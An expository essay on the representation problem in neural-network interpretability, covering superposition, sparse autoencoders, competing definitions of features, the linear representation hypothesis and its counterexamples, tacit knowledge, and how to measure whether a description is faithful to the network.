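# The representation problem in interpretability: what a good description of a neural network's internals should look like, and why it is hard to find

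## The problem of describing what happens inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A computer tunes those settings automatically until the function does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out the resulting procedure, which nobody wrote down. The representation problem is that researchers have to choose the parts in which to describe the inside of a network before they can explain what it does, and a trained network has no labelled parts.

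### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the settings that training adjusts, and they stay the same once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. Most networks work in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. "An activation" means the whole list at one layer for one input.

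A neuron is one element of a hidden layer and outputs a single number. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −2 and no bias outputs 1 when it receives 3 and 1. When it receives 3 and 2, the total is −1, so it outputs 0.

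An activation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed vector. Projecting an activation onto it (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products) measures how much of the direction the activation contains.

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a vector representing the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP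 (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each token separately. After the last layer, a final map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but the neurons that write to it far outnumber its dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the ratio is about a hundred to one.

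The residual stream's axes are also arbitrary, at least in theory. If you rotate the stream and every weight matrix that touches it to match, the individual numbers in the stream change but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. In technical terms, the stream has no privileged basis. An MLP layer does have one, because the ReLU acts on each neuron's number separately and would give different results after a rotation. In practice, some of the residual stream's coordinates do turn out to be special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

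The rotation is a simple example of the representation problem. Two sets of numbers can carry out the same computation even when their individual coordinates have nothing in common, so reading the coordinates does not by itself show what the network represents.

### Two things called a representation

Researchers use the word "representation" both for a network's activation vector and for an analyst's description of that vector as a combination of chosen parts. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) gives the example of a vision network processing a picture of a dog. The activation is a long list of numbers. An analyst might describe it as a sum of a few vectors, one for dog fur in one part of the picture, one for a grassy texture in another, and one for part of a nose.

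"Description" is the better word for the analyst's version because a description can be wrong. The statement that an activation consists of fur, grass and nose is a hypothesis about the list of numbers the network computed. Somebody else might divide the same list into different parts that add up to the same total.

### Why exact numbers are not enough

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can recompute every activation on any input, but that does not explain how the network works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes this problem. Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and people understand those lines well enough to teach them. Training then produces millions of weights, all open to inspection, yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how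 the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that a successful explanation would provide an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a powerful network directly, without training.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, begins *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) with the curse of dimensionality, which is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An input of only 100 yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, so researchers can't go through a network's behaviour case by case. They can avoid this problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by explaining the behaviour around one input at a time, as saliency maps do when they mark the pixels that mattered for one picture. Neither approach explains a large network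 as a whole.

Reverse engineers of ordinary software face the same exponential growth in possible inputs, and they often succeed anyway. They start from a compiled program, which is the version the processor runs and lacks the author's variable names. The program accepts too many inputs to check one by one, but its code is a finite description that does not grow exponentially. In Olah's comparison, a network's weights correspond to the compiled program, and its activations correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs.

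A weight specifies how strongly one activation value affects a later one. Like the statement y = x + 5, it is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Understanding the weights therefore requires understanding the activations, but activations are high-dimensional too, so the number of cases to understand again grows exponentially. Programmers avoid this problem because a program's memory is divided into variables. Twenty on/off variables have about a million joint settings, but a reader has only twenty meanings to learn. Olah concludes that activations must likewise be divided into "independently understandable pieces". The pieces have to be understood independently because, if the meaning of one depended on the values of all the others, the reader would again have a million cases to learn.

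Olah considers some ways around this. One is to study only realistic inputs, which fill a small part of the space of all inputs. Olah once favoured this idea but now thinks that part is still far too big, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. Another is to describe the network purely in terms of its inputs and outputs, but this works only for a few special networks, such as transformers with only attention layers.

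A harder objection is that the comparison with software may assume that a network can be split into pieces the way a program can. A compiled program splits into variables because a programmer put them there, but nobody did that for a trained network. The argument shows only that we would need such pieces to understand the network, not that they exist. Finding them would also not be enough. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note, the weights connecting even perfect pieces would remain tangled, though the note still describes reading a network like a program as the field's ambitious hope.

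Lillicrap and Kording give a reason for deeper pessimism about understanding networks, if understanding requires a short description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a compact set for Go, and any short list leaves out many other rules that matter. Recognising objects depends on endless particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them, and no principle generates these facts. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand than the originals.

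Olah does not promise a short description. Compiled operating systems are also enormous, and people do eventually understand them. The two views are compatible if the whole description can be long while only a small part of it is needed for any single input, just as a reader needs only a few entries in a thick dictionary to understand a sentence. Much of the later work on the problem is an attempt to find such a description.

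### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps:

1. Decompose the network into simpler parts.
2. Describe the parts, by forming hypotheses about what each one does and how they interact. This covers both what makes a part active and what it changes further on.
3. Validate the descriptions by testing whether the hypotheses are correct.

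When a test fails, the analyst often can't tell what to revise. The label may be wrong, or the network may not contain the part it describes. This is why the choice of parts matters so much to the later steps of the analysis.

An alternative approach skips the first step and searches the network for whatever matches a chosen human concept. This can fail because a network may not use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. A search for carried digits would have missed this method.

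### Polysemanticity and superposition

The easiest decomposition to try is neuron by neuron, since the architecture already supplies those units. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in its own small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to ask for web pages. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model.

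A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. A feature is roughly a property that the network is thought to represent, such as "this text is in Korean", though researchers disagree about the exact definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

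The hypothesis assumes that features combine by addition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures came close to the activations for the third. Ten further examples supported this pattern, which did not appear in the raw pixels.

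Polysemanticity, which researchers observe in individual neurons, is easy to confuse with superposition, a theory about a whole layer that would explain it. Superposition is not the only possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise can't distinguish between three equally likely words. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, there are always two equally likely words, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though the model has no superposition.

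### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case of superposition fits on a sheet of paper. Take an activation with two coordinates and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

When a feature is active, the network adds its direction to the activation. We can read the features back by projecting the activation onto each direction and applying a ReLU.

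| Active features | Activation | Projections onto d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the method recovers it exactly. The other two directions each receive −0.5 because they overlap with the active one, and the ReLU sets these values to zero. When two features are active, the method identifies the right pair but at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no features are active. Reading the layer one coordinate at a time would reveal only polysemantic units, because the first coordinate changes with all three features and the second with two of them.

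How well this arrangement works depends on how rare the features are. If each is active independently on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on about 13.5% of inputs, two on 0.7%, and all three on one input in 8,000. If each is active half the time, all three are active on one input in eight, and the arrangement is useless. Elhage and colleagues note in their toy-model paper that the equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. It fails to represent (1, 1, 1), where all three features are active, but sparse data rarely contain that combination.

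Perpendicular directions have none of these difficulties, since every activation then splits between them in exactly one way. For overlapping directions, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, extend a classical condition from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, and let K be the largest number of directions that any activation uses. The parts stay distinguishable as long as

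μ < 1/(2K − 1).

Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an adapted inner product, but ordinary projection is enough for the triangle and gives μ = 0.5. For K = 1 the bound is 1, so the triangle passes. For K = 2 the bound is 1/3 and the triangle fails, because the activation for features 1 and 2 together is exactly −d₃, which could equally be feature 3 at negative strength. Requiring strengths to be non-negative rules out this alternative.

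### Sparse autoencoders

In the triangle the three directions were known from the start. Somebody studying a real network has only the activations, and must find the directions and their strengths at the same time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes

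f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where the matrix W and the bias vectors b and c are settings that the SAE learns. The result f is a list of m non-negative numbers, with m usually much larger than the number of dimensions of x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, with direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ on this input. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often prefer this word to "feature", which already has several meanings. The separate word is useful because an SAE always produces latents, whether or not the network contains features that match them.

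Training adjusts all the settings to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the copy gets worse. The rest is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Analysts usually want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low, but a count changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead. The directions dᵢ must also keep a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match, without changing anything else.

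Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this type on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They chose such a simple encoder partly because finding the sparsest exact solution is computationally intractable in general, and partly because they worried that a more powerful search might recover structure that the network itself cannot use.

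The triangle also shows that a low loss is weak evidence of a good description. Suppose an SAE has the three correct directions, its encoder projects onto them, and its biases are zero. When all three features are active, the input is zero, so no latent fires and the output is zero. The reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is zero, but the SAE has missed all three features. In a real network the analyst must also choose m and λ, and as Hänni and colleagues observe, there are no known features to check the choice against.

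Judging a description therefore requires criteria from outside the training loss. A description should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, in its activations, its outputs or its steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats faithfulness as non-negotiable. A description should also be sparse, using few parts on any one input. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that an explanation with a thousand terms is unusable even when every term makes sense. It should be interpretable, so that people can understand each part and predict from its description when it acts and what it does. Finally, it should be unique, so that two analysts who apply the same standards to the same network find the same parts.

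## What the parts of a representation could be

Researchers who look for features in a network use the word in at least five senses, which pick out different things.

### Five definitions of a feature

The broadest definition is that a feature is a property of the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes this precise by treating each feature as a function from an input to a number that measures the presence of a concept. By itself, the broad definition doesn't rule out any activation in a network, because every activation depends on the input. Even the output of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars would count as a feature.

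Under a narrower definition, a feature is a human concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. These features are easy to search for, but a network may not use them. For example, a network can do modular addition without carrying digits.

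Other researchers define a feature as a direction in activation space. Directions are easy to compute with, but there are infinitely many of them and most presumably mean nothing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in their toy-model paper that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition doesn't rely on human concepts, but nobody knows how large the network would have to be. Finally, a feature can be a variable in the network's algorithm, an intermediate result that later steps use. Such a variable may have no everyday name. For example, a program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, but the counter need not describe anything in the program's input or output.

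These definitions give different results for a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In a 2023 experiment described by Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to the model's activations. A linear probe reads a property off an activation by projecting the activation onto a learned direction. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers.

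Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. The disc is black when s × m = +1. A linear probe can add m and s but can't multiply them, which is why it can fail to find the colour even if both numbers are easy to read.

| Definition | Is "there is a black disc on this square" a feature? |
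|---|---|
| Property of the input | Yes, because the moves so far settle it |
| Human concept | Yes, and it is the obvious one to look for |
| Direction in activation space | No, or only a poor one |
| What a large enough network would give a neuron | Nobody knows |
| Variable in the algorithm | Apparently not, since the network seems to track "mine" and "yours" |

### The linear representation hypothesis

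The linear representation hypothesis is the most influential proposal about how features relate to directions. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022, and 612 by December 2025. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah reduces it to two conditions:

- Composition is addition. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
- Intensity is scaling. When a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer but keeps pointing the same way.

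In symbols, an activation x has the form

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength on this input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also requires that no strength is negative and that at most K of them differ from zero on any one input. An SAE's decoder has the same form, so anyone who reads its latents as the network's features is relying on some version of the hypothesis.

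According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a feature's strength, or intensity, often shows how much of a property is present if that property comes in degrees, such as loudness or redness, but analysts shouldn't assume this for every feature.

The two conditions cover how a network writes features into an activation, but not whether a later layer can read them back out, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls linear accessibility. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). An input with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 produces (5, 3). Taking the dot product of this activation with the cat vector gives 5 instead of 2. The dot product with (1, −1) gives the correct strength for cat, 2, and the dot product with (0, 1) gives the correct strength for happy, 3. These reading vectors work because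 each is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector. A feature can therefore have different directions for writing and reading, and a probe finds the reading direction.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2024 that people were using the linear representation hypothesis in two senses. The weak form holds that some features are directions, and the strong form holds that all of them are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the strong form as a claim about "all or the vast majority" of features, so a few counterexamples would not refute it.

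The weak form has plenty of support. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the Golden Gate Bridge. But the support is uneven. One study they list found linear representations for relations between words that often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The weak form is also nearly impossible to refute, because one success establishes it regardless of how many failures there are. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data.

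The strong form is easier to test, since a single clear counterexample is enough.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. If latitude and longitude are independent, they are two features. Dog breeds that each have their own direction and never occur together are many features. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On the unit circle, a point whose horizontal coordinate is 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.

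Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

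Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. They fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved an activation to another day's position in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. This is good evidence that the plane holds most of the information the model needs about the starting day, but it does not show how the model does the sum. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 questions right.

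Single directions describe the circle badly, whether an analyst uses the plane's two axes or one direction per day. With Monday at angle zero and the other days spaced about 51 degrees apart, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, so neither axis means anything by itself. The seven directions identify every day but leave out the calendar order and the fact that "two days later" is the same 103-degree turn from any starting day.

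Olah replies that the circle refutes only the idea that features are one-dimensional, which an earlier definition of the hypothesis had combined with linearity. Each point on a circle can still define a ray from the centre, with the feature getting stronger along the ray and its meaning changing with the angle, so features can still be added and scaled. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. Olah thinks linearity matters far more than dimension, because most interpretability methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features, but if linearity failed, researchers would have to revisit basic questions such as how to read the weights.

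It is still unclear what makes a circle of the days of the week one feature instead of seven. Olah suggested continuity as a sign. If a model puts "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle looks like a single object. Engels and colleagues had found something like this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

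*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) repeated the test with more controls, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the weekday activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does store the time of day, but outside that plane.

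Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved towards the centre as the odds evened out, which is close to what "intensity is scaling" predicts. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days.

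On this evidence, a list of seven directions loses only the order of the days, and the circle is a weaker counterexample than it seemed in 2024. Gupta and colleagues caution that the words for the weekdays account for a good part of the stepped pattern, and that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently because days are discrete.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how separate features could end up in a circle. They trained a small network to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word was a separate yes-or-no feature by construction, yet the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the network saved space by giving similar directions to words that occur together. The overlap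 also helps, because "December" in a passage adds to the evidence for "Christmas".

Other shapes do reflect a quantity that the network computes with. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to name the compass direction from one US city to another, using data in which every pair of cities appeared equally often. The network learned a map of the cities. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the part of the activations that encoded the two map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part. They therefore suggest checking whether a shape matches the way its members occur together in the data. In a large language model, it will often be hard to tell whether a shape comes from these patterns in the data or from the computation, because items such as days and months follow the calendar in both text and arithmetic.

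### Position stored as size

A more serious counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. The running vectors had 48 to 1,024 dimensions, and even the smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

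Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions. They tested this by replacing one position's share of the vector with the share from another sequence and checking whether the output changed to match. This worked 91% of the time at 512 dimensions and 100% at 1,024, but never at 48 or 64. Treating pairs of neighbouring symbols as the units worked no better in the smallest networks.

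Those networks seem to store position as size. As a simplified example, give each symbol one direction and scale it by 1 in first place, 0.1 in second and 0.01 in third. The sequence "b a c" becomes

b + 0.1a + 0.01c,

and "c a b" becomes c + 0.1a + 0.01b. To read the sequence back, the network outputs the largest symbol, subtracts it, and repeats the process with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because reading them means peeling off one layer at a time. The attraction for a small network is economy. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far too many to fit comfortably in 64 dimensions, but the onion needs only 30 directions.

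To test this, they swapped a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding another's, both scaled for the chosen position. This worked 83% of the time at 48 dimensions and 87% at 64. It also worked about 95% of the time in the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so the swap alone can't show which scheme a network uses. The evidence for the onion is the swap together with the failure of the linear alternatives. Probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-dimensional networks, while probes that peeled it succeeded.

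A list of directions is misleading here. It would show a lot of b, a little a and almost no c, although all three symbols are equally present. The sequence "b b" would appear as a single entry of strength 1.1. Unlike the weekday circle, the onion breaks the condition that intensity is scaling, so it refutes the strong form as a universal law. Its relevance to language models is less clear, because it appeared only in small networks doing a task that suits it, and Csordás and colleagues didn't look for it in transformers. They point out, though, that language models also have to fit many features into a relatively small residual stream.

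### Line length on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for curved units in a large model. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input consists only of tokens, so it also has to work out their lengths.

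When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. In this literature, a curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold. A linear probe predicts the character count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so an analyst who looked only at the probe might conclude that the count is represented by a single direction. The curve is a compromise between a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would use up 150 dimensions, and a single straight line, which would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart.

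Two experiments linked the curve to the model's behaviour. Deleting the six-dimensional space greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within those six dimensions, moving an activation from the average for 42 characters to the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary, a relative of the SAE, that split the curve into ten features with overlapping ranges. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three neighbouring features together recovered the position on the curve quite closely, with slight kinks. Describing the curve with single directions therefore loses little information but makes the description more complicated. To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for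 the line width at a fixed offset. A feature-by-feature description turns that one rotation into many separate interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The geometric description avoids this complexity but takes a lot of researchers' time, and it is practical mainly when somebody already knows which quantity to look for.

Later work found similar curves in other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small transformer on line breaks and found that a counting curve emerged abruptly, just as the model's predictions became accurate. Deleting the curve early in training had no effect, but its influence grew as it formed. In open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found SAE latents that each respond to a limited range of positions. Automatically generated labels for those latents often missed their role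 in counting, which is a practical drawback of describing a curve piece by piece.

Work from 2026 complicates the view that representations are made of directions, but does not replace it. Models contain curves and use some of them, but a neat shape in a plot may also be a few separate features that happen to lie in order. Telling the two apart takes experiments on the points between those features.

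### The strong feature hypothesis and tacit representation

Circles and curves are still explicit representations, since some part of the activation stands for the day or the count. Smith (2024) went further and questioned whether everything a network knows has to be represented explicitly. Smith argued against the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong linear hypothesis with the assumption that every direction has one meaning people can understand. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and a safety team could read through it for anything dangerous.

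One of Smith's objections is that the world has no fixed set of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a family of breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with more than six entries might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", and an even larger one could in principle memorise every example. Adding entries makes the dictionary more detailed but not necessarily a better explanation. Smith also argues that some variables, like the counter in a loop, make sense only to someone who already understands the procedure they belong to.

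The deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it had knowledge that is not explicitly represented inside it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes and analyses Dennett's classic example, in which a chess programmer said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to the instruction "get the queen out early".

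Cummins describes how a chess program could keep moving its queen early even though no variable in its memory represents that tendency. The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well. Its scoring rule, designed for later in the game, favors aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program often runs out of other acceptable moves and moves the queen.

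Smith thinks some tacit knowledge is unavoidable. A network might have an internal representation of a chessboard, but something then has to use it to choose a move. If that step consulted another representation, something would have to use that one too, so at some point a process must act without consulting one. A network could follow the rule for how knights move without having a feature that represents the rule. The same could be true of goals. Bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim anywhere, and a model might pursue a goal that is missing from a catalogue of its features.

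In reply, Cummins accepts that systems contain information they don't represent, but objects to treating it all alike. A rule that a program stores and looks up differs from one it merely executes, and both differ from a habit that arises because opponents tend to respond in a certain way. In the queen example, someone who read the scoring rule and the order in which the program examines moves could predict the early queen moves. Similarly, we may be able to study a network's tacit knowledge through its weights and the interactions between its parts, even if no activation encodes it. A habit that depends on opponents is harder to study, because inspecting the program alone would not reveal it.

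A defender of the strong linear hypothesis can also say that all the directions exist and people lack words for some of them. This is hard to rule out with current methods, but saying so means giving up the assumption that people could understand every direction in the catalogue. Smith replies that a mechanism would count against the hypothesis if it clearly did a job and directions described it badly. The onion networks are the clearest example so far.

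The chess argument shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of a language model works that way. Smith accepts that many features are directions and that SAEs can be useful without the strong hypothesis. Finding a direction for deception, for example, would be worthwhile whatever the rest of the model is like. But concluding that the model can't deceive because no such direction was found requires the catalogue to be complete.

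## Faithfulness to the network

A description can match a network in three ways. It can rebuild the network's activations (reconstruction), produce the same outputs (behaviour), or use the same steps to reach them (mechanism). A description can match in one of these ways and fail to match in the next, and most published scores cover only the first two.

Plausibility differs from all three. In a 2020 paper on language processing, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg called an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe mislabelling a unit in their description of Claude 3.5 Haiku. After looking at texts in which the unit was active, they labelled it as standing for sums ending in 5. When they checked all sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded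 to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The first label was plausible because such sums do end in 5, but it wrongly implied that the unit would respond to 32 + 43.

### Rebuilding the activations

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance. If x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation, then

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

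A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A description that ignores the input and always returns the average activation scores 0.

The fraction of variance explained gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, but these may not be the ones that affect the network's output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 9,999 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. A description that keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with its average explains 99.99% of the variance but loses all the information the next layer uses.

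Real models are closer to this example than one might expect. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often nearly the same whatever the text says. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten models and found that, because of these values, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. SAEs reproduce that direction almost perfectly, which makes their overall score look good. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

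unexplained variance overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance outside the direction.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounted for about 99.89% of the total variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan remove this direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the direction dominated, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44% at the same sparsity. Behaviour still needs a separate test, because even a small reconstruction error can affect something the network relies on.

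### Reproducing the behaviour

To measure behavioural faithfulness, researchers run the model on some text up to a chosen layer, replace x with its reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers run as normal. Then they compare the predictions with those of the untouched model.

The most common comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

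How accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a network's activations is often a poor guide to how well it preserves the network's behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 or 160 active latents. The extra latents made little difference to explained variance, but they generally brought the model's loss closer to the original. In layers 2 to 4, SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP outputs were much worse at preserving the model's performance than in the first two layers, even though explained variance stayed substantial.

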